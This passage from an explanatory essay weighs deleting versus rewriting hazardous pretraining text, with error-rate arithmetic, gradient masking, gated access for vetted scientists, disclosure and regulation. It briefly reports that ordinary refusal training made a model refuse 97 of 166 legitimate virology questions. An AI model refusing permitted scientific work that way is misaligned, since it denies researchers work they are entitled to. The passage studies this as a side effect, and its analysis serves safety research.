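| Measurement | Facts survive rewriting | Rewriting improves behaviour | Deletion is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before fine-tuning | rewritten close to raw, deleted near chance | rewritten close to raw | deleted well above chance where details follow from ordinary cheese-making |
| Willingness after mathematics | no firm prediction | rewritten lowest, deleted above raw | no firm prediction |
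| Correct answers after hostile fine-tuning | rewritten close to raw, deleted far lower | rewritten below raw | all similar once the models can search for the documents |

Defenders and critics of rewriting agree on the first row as it applies to the rewritten model. They disagree about whether the gain in willingness is large and durable enough to make up for the knowledge that rewriting leaves intact.

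The existing figures give a rough idea of how large it would have to be. If willingness and knowledge are independent, deletion leads to fewer correct harmful answers than rewriting when

knowledge after deletion ÷ knowledge after rewriting < willingness after rewriting ÷ willingness after deletion

With the rates from Maini's series, the right-hand side is 33.6 ÷ 43.8, or 0.77, for rewriting alone, so deletion would do better if it removed at least a quarter of the knowledge. The filters from O'Brien's team removed about half of their model's advantage over guessing by the least favourable measure, and Anthropic's filters removed a third. For Maini's full package, which includes refusals, lessons and tags, the right-hand side falls to 8.4 ÷ 43.8, or 0.19. Deletion would then have to remove about four-fifths of the knowledge, and only the cloze results suggest that it can.

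These figures come from different models and different kinds of harm, so they are only a rough guide. They also apply only after harmless fine-tuning. Hostile fine-tuning pushes willingness towards one in every model, which raises the threshold towards one as well, so almost any loss of knowledge would favour deletion.

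## Combining deletion with rewriting

A developer can delete some parts of a corpus and rewrite others. Deletion suits precise hazardous facts, while rewriting seems to improve how a model behaves around abuse, propaganda and similar text. A combined pipeline would delete the hazardous facts first and then rewrite the harmful text that remains. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full sequence, but O'Brien and colleagues built most of the deletion step, and Maini and colleagues built the rewriting step.

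### Finding and deleting the core

Specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security first decide which facts and procedures belong to the core, regardless of tone. A courteous journal article and a boastful forum post get the same label if they contain the same procedure. Chen and colleagues got better results from labelled examples than from written rules, so the specialists should also label real documents, including hard cases such as vaccine research.

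The next step is to screen the whole corpus with a method that needs little compute, such as a keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which runs on ordinary processors. The screen should flag too many documents rather than too few, because a later stage can clear the harmless ones but only checks documents that the screen has flagged.

A trained classifier then reviews the flagged documents. It has to recognise the core in a lecture or an exam as well as in a paper, so O'Brien's team trained its classifier on rewritten versions of each paper. The team kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier could not score well by remembering papers from training. A combined pipeline should also train the classifier on podcasts, children's conversations and the other styles its own rewriter produces, so that the same classifier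 can check the rewriter's output.

This training doesn't help with documents that never reach the classifier. A lecture that explains a procedure in everyday words may contain fewer than two of the listed terms, so the screen would pass it. The developer can estimate how often this happens by running the classifier on a random sample of passed documents and having specialists read what it flags.

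The developer deletes a whole document if most of it belongs to the core. When a long, useful paper contains only a few dangerous sentences, deleting just those sentences does less damage to neighbouring knowledge than deleting the paper, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found with medical text. The developer then replaces the deleted text with science that the classifier has cleared, so the model still trains on plenty of biology and chemistry.

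None of this takes much computation. The filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. Generating rewritten examples for the classifier used about half of the whole pipeline's computation.

### Rewriting the rest and checking it

Suppose that dyeing wool were the hazard, and the corpus contained this post:

> Only idiots buy dye. You simmer 200 g of onion skins in 4 litres of water for an hour, strain it, and hold 100 g of damp wool in the liquid at 80 °C for 45 minutes. If the colour is patchy, you crammed the pot.

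The specialists have decided that the quantities, times, temperature and closing tip belong to the core. Deleting those spans leaves the insult and a vague outline:

> Only idiots buy dye. Simmer onion skins in water, strain it, and hold damp wool in it.

A rewriting model might turn that into this:

Shop dye is a sensible choice for wool and gives more predictable colours, though a few of the people who dye at home with onion skins look down on anyone who buys it. Home dyers often get patchy wool because they put too much in the pot.

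The last sentence restores the tip. The tip was missing from the shortened post, but the rewriter had learned it from its training data. A rewriter trained on unfiltered text could fill gaps in a dangerous document in the same way. A developer could reduce that risk by using a rewriter trained on filtered text, but would still need to check the output.

One check is to ask whether someone could answer questions about the deleted details from the rewritten text. Before deletion, a model writes the questions from the original document. Another model then tries to answer them with the rewritten text in its prompt. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* offers a usable design, although O'Brien's team built it to test models and not documents. The reader should know little about the subject, or it will answer from memory. The filtered models from that project might serve well, because they answered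 such questions well when given the source abstract. If A is the share of questions the reader gets right, then

leak = (A_rewrite − A_none) / (A_original − A_none)

where "none" means that the reader has no text to consult. If it scores 90% with the original, 10% with nothing and 30% with the rewrite, the leak is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A leak of zero means that the rewrite was no help with these questions.

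The reader should see all rewrites of a document together, because a detail missing from one may appear in another. It should also write its own answers, since multiple-choice options give clues. Marking those answers right or wrong can still miss useful information. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) used three language models as judges to look for procedures, conditions, quantities, materials and similar detail in answers to the biology questions from WMDP. A model that had undergone unlearning answered 8.4% of the questions correctly. But on the 142 questions whose correct answers contained usable detail, at least one judge found such detail in 38.7% of the model's responses. A developer could have similar judges read the rewritten text directly.

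The questions and their answers together summarize the hazardous core, so the developer has to guard them as carefully as the deleted documents.

### A hundred million documents

An example with invented but plausible figures shows how errors build up. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 0.5% of them contain part of the core. The filter as a whole catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

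| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 490,000 | 4,975,000 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 94,525,000 |

The filter deletes about ten harmless documents for each hazardous one. The 98% detection rate comes from a test of O'Brien's keyword screen and is probably optimistic. The 0.5% share of hazardous documents may be too high. If only one document in 10,000 were hazardous, the filter would miss 200 and still delete about 5 million harmless ones.

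The misses are hard to find afterwards. In the example, a random sample of 100,000 kept documents would contain about ten of them.

To save some of the harmless documents, the developer could have a larger model review everything the filter flagged. If the larger model correctly cleared 90% of the harmless documents and wrongly cleared 5% of the hazardous ones, it would save nearly 4.5 million harmless documents but return 24,500 hazardous ones to the corpus, more than tripling the number missed. Anthropic's two-step filter may have failed this way.

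Rewriting can multiply the hazardous documents that deletion misses. If the pipeline turns each of the 10,000 missed documents into twelve versions, the training data contains 120,000 hazardous documents. This is a worst case, because neutral technical prose would seldom go to the rewriter. If only a tenth of the missed documents sounded harmful enough to rewrite, the training data would contain 9,000 originals and 12,000 rewrites. Writing one version of each document would avoid the multiplication.

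Screening the output again helps only to a limited extent. If the second screening caught 90% of the 120,000 rewrites, 12,000 would remain, which is more than the number of documents originally missed. It would probably catch fewer, because a classifier that missed a document is likely to miss its rewrites for the same reason.

### Why deletion has to come first

Suppose the developer reversed the order and rewrote all 500,000 hazardous documents before filtering. Twelve versions of each make 6 million, and a filter that catches 98% would miss 120,000, exactly as many as before. But the survivors would come from far more sources. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance that at least one version of a given document survived would be

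1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215

so some 108,000 of the original documents would leave at least one version in the training data. With deletion first, all the survivors come from the same 10,000 documents. Since a model needs only one source to have a chance of learning a detail, the reversed order exposes it to about eleven times as many sources.

Rewriting would also make filtering harder. Keyword screens depend on technical vocabulary, which rewriting replaces with words suited to a younger or more general reader. If the share of versions caught fell to 90%, about 359,000 of the 500,000 documents would still have at least one version left.

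These figures apply if the rewrites are faithful. Some rewrites would lose the dangerous details, but this can't be relied on. Deleting first also avoids rewriting documents that the filter would later remove.

### Methods that tolerate labelling errors

When deletion misses a document, nothing in an ordinary training run limits what the model learns from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the damage with selective gradient masking, a method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model that the developer can remove.

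The developer divides the parameters into a reserved set, θ_f, and the rest, θ_r, and sorts the training data into three groups:

| Training text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | the text changes only θ_f |
| Labelled as safe | θ_f is switched off, and the text changes only θ_r |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | the text can change both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters, θ_f, to zero. The method tolerates labelling errors because these parameters specialise early in the unwanted subject. Later training on unlabelled text about that subject mainly adjusts the parameters that already handle it.

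To measure how well this works, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it, and asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to reach the same ability. In one run, 144 million missed tokens taught the model only as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary one:

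leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For deletion, leakage is one by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the classifier misses. In the largest model in this experiment, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models. At a leakage of 0.01, a model would learn about as much from the 10,000 missed documents in the earlier example as it normally would from 100.

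That is probably too optimistic for weapons-relevant text, because dangerous biology shares its vocabulary with vaccine research and is harder to separate from it than Spanish is from English. The team's other, more realistic experiment used Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the encyclopedia. The model lost more biology than one trained without the biology articles, and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than one trained without articles on any of those subjects.

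The removal also held up fairly well against retraining. Retraining had to include 92 million tokens of biology text before the model caught up with an unfiltered one. The stricter of the two filters led to the same figure, while a standard unlearning method led to 13 million. Some of this resistance may come from the model being less capable overall. The researchers also compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early so that both had the same general ability, and the two recovered at similar rates in the later stages of retraining.

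The method made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient, a far larger loss than filtering caused. The models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous knowledge, so the results cover only how well they predict text. Shilov and colleagues expect a model treated this way to use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, as filtered models do, and present the method as one of several layers of defence.

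A developer could combine this method with deletion by removing the documents that clearly belong to the core and routing the doubtful ones to the reserved parameters. Nobody has tested whether the method would confine knowledge from rewritten documents. A procedure rewritten as a child's conversation might look so unlike the labelled papers that training on it would mostly change the ordinary parameters.

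### Access for legitimate scientists

Some people, such as virologists and biodefence planners, need the information the pipeline removes. Roland and colleagues call separate models for different users a gold standard for controlling access, but say that training and running several is too expensive.

Their alternative, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. A provider could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues' selective masking also yields two models from one training run, one before the reserved parameters are set to zero and one after. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tried it in a production training pipeline, and its tests measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks.

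O'Brien's team proposed a library of dual-use papers for trusted users. This would be simpler, because the provider could add or withdraw papers without retraining a model. But a model that reads about a field only when asked may be less useful to a specialist than one that learned it in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues cite some evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining works less well.

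Lee and colleagues propose keeping the knowledge in the model and controlling when the model reveals it. They put a special token before hazardous sentences during further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on each hazardous question twice, once with the token followed by the correct answer and once with a refusal and no token. The public never receives the token, and typing it into a question made the model refuse slightly more often. A provider could presumably insert it for vetted users.

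In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model refused most of the questions. Its average on general and biological subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%, whereas ordinary refusal training cut it to 47.9%. Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54). This supports the argument that a model refuses better when it understands what it is refusing. However, Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out also refused selectively.

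The method is an alternative to deletion only for closed models, because someone with the weights could supply the token directly.

Any system for vetted users also needs secure storage for the deleted documents. In the example of 100 million documents, the deleted set would be about 18 times richer in hazardous material than the original corpus, and it could save an attacker much of the work of assembling text for retraining. Maiwald and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale. They had shown that retraining could cheaply reverse filtering in protein models, so they withheld their model weights, the deleted data and the retraining code. They also argued for controls on access to models and data.

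### What developers disclose

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading developers now do some basic filtering of their pretraining data for safety. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements by frontier developers in 2025, they found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed or how they had judged the result. Casper and colleagues similarly complain that model cards, the documents that accompany releases, often omit how much data was filtered and how much computation was used to filter it. Without those figures, nobody can explain why filtering seemed to work in *Deep Ignorance* and not in gpt-oss. The post by Chen and colleagues is unusually informative, but it describes an experiment, not the training of a released Claude model.

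The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is an example. Beam is Reflection's open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The report mentions no filter for weapons-relevant text, although it covers tests of Beam's biology knowledge at length. Beam scored 48.5% on questions about routine laboratory work and troubleshooting, compared with a reference score of 33% for human experts.

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, which under its framework means that the model does not materially expand the threat beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose. A developer that uses this standard has less reason to delete dangerous knowledge if its competitors' models already have it.

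The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions filtering, but developers decide whether to use it. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess systemic risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must reduce unacceptable risks to an acceptable level before going further, and one way to do so is to filter and clean the training data.

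BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists filtering, changing a model's behaviour and releasing it in stages among measures that "may be appropriate". Rewriting might count as filtering or as changing behaviour. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before putting a model on the market, so regulators may learn more about filtering than the public does. According to *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models*, the transparency chapter requires developers to publish a detailed summary of their training data. The summary could name the sources without revealing which passages a filter had removed.

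### Where the core ends

The main objection to the pipeline is that nobody can precisely define the hazardous core. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to define acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, and they avoided the problem by using WMDP as their target.

Lee and colleagues roughly measured how much hazardous and ordinary biology overlap. They recorded a model's internal state as it read hazardous biology questions from WMDP and ordinary virology questions from MMLU, then plotted both sets in two dimensions. The region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions also contained 43% of the virology questions. Two dimensions leave out most of what the model represents, so the true overlap may be smaller. But the overlap caused problems in practice for ordinary refusal training, which made the model refuse 97 of the 166 virology questions.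 With the special token, the model still refused 33.

A blurred boundary makes errors unavoidable, but a developer can still decide which errors to prefer. If p is the probability that a document belongs to the core, H is the harm from keeping a hazardous document and V is the value lost by deleting a harmless one, deletion is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

Choosing a classifier threshold always involves a judgement about how bad it is to keep a hazardous document compared with losing a harmless one. *Deep Ignorance* used 0.0105 as its stricter threshold. If its classifier's scores were true probabilities, that threshold would suit someone who considered keeping a hazardous document about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939, which would imply that losing a harmless document was about 15 times as bad as keeping a hazardous one. Neither team reasoned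 this way, and scores from different classifiers are not comparable. Publishing the judgement behind a threshold would let other people dispute it.

The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. An unusual protocol with exact values can be clearly inside the core even if specialists disagree about a hundred neighbouring papers, and they can delete the clear cases without settling the others. They can leave doubtful documents in the corpus, route them to removable parameters or reserve them for vetted users. Casper and colleagues single out computer security as a harder case because attackers and defenders use closely intertwined skills.

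Whoever decides what to delete and what to rewrite also gains some power over what models know. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and trained classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence other companies' models without the developers knowing. Rewriting carries the same risk, since a rewriter can add slanted commentary as easily as a safety warning.

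Developers could answer part of this concern by publishing their definitions and error rates, and by deleting only technical details that help cause mass harm. They can't publish the deleted passages or the full set of labelled examples without revealing the information they meant to remove, so outside specialists with access to the deleted material would have to check that the filter removed only what the developers said it would.
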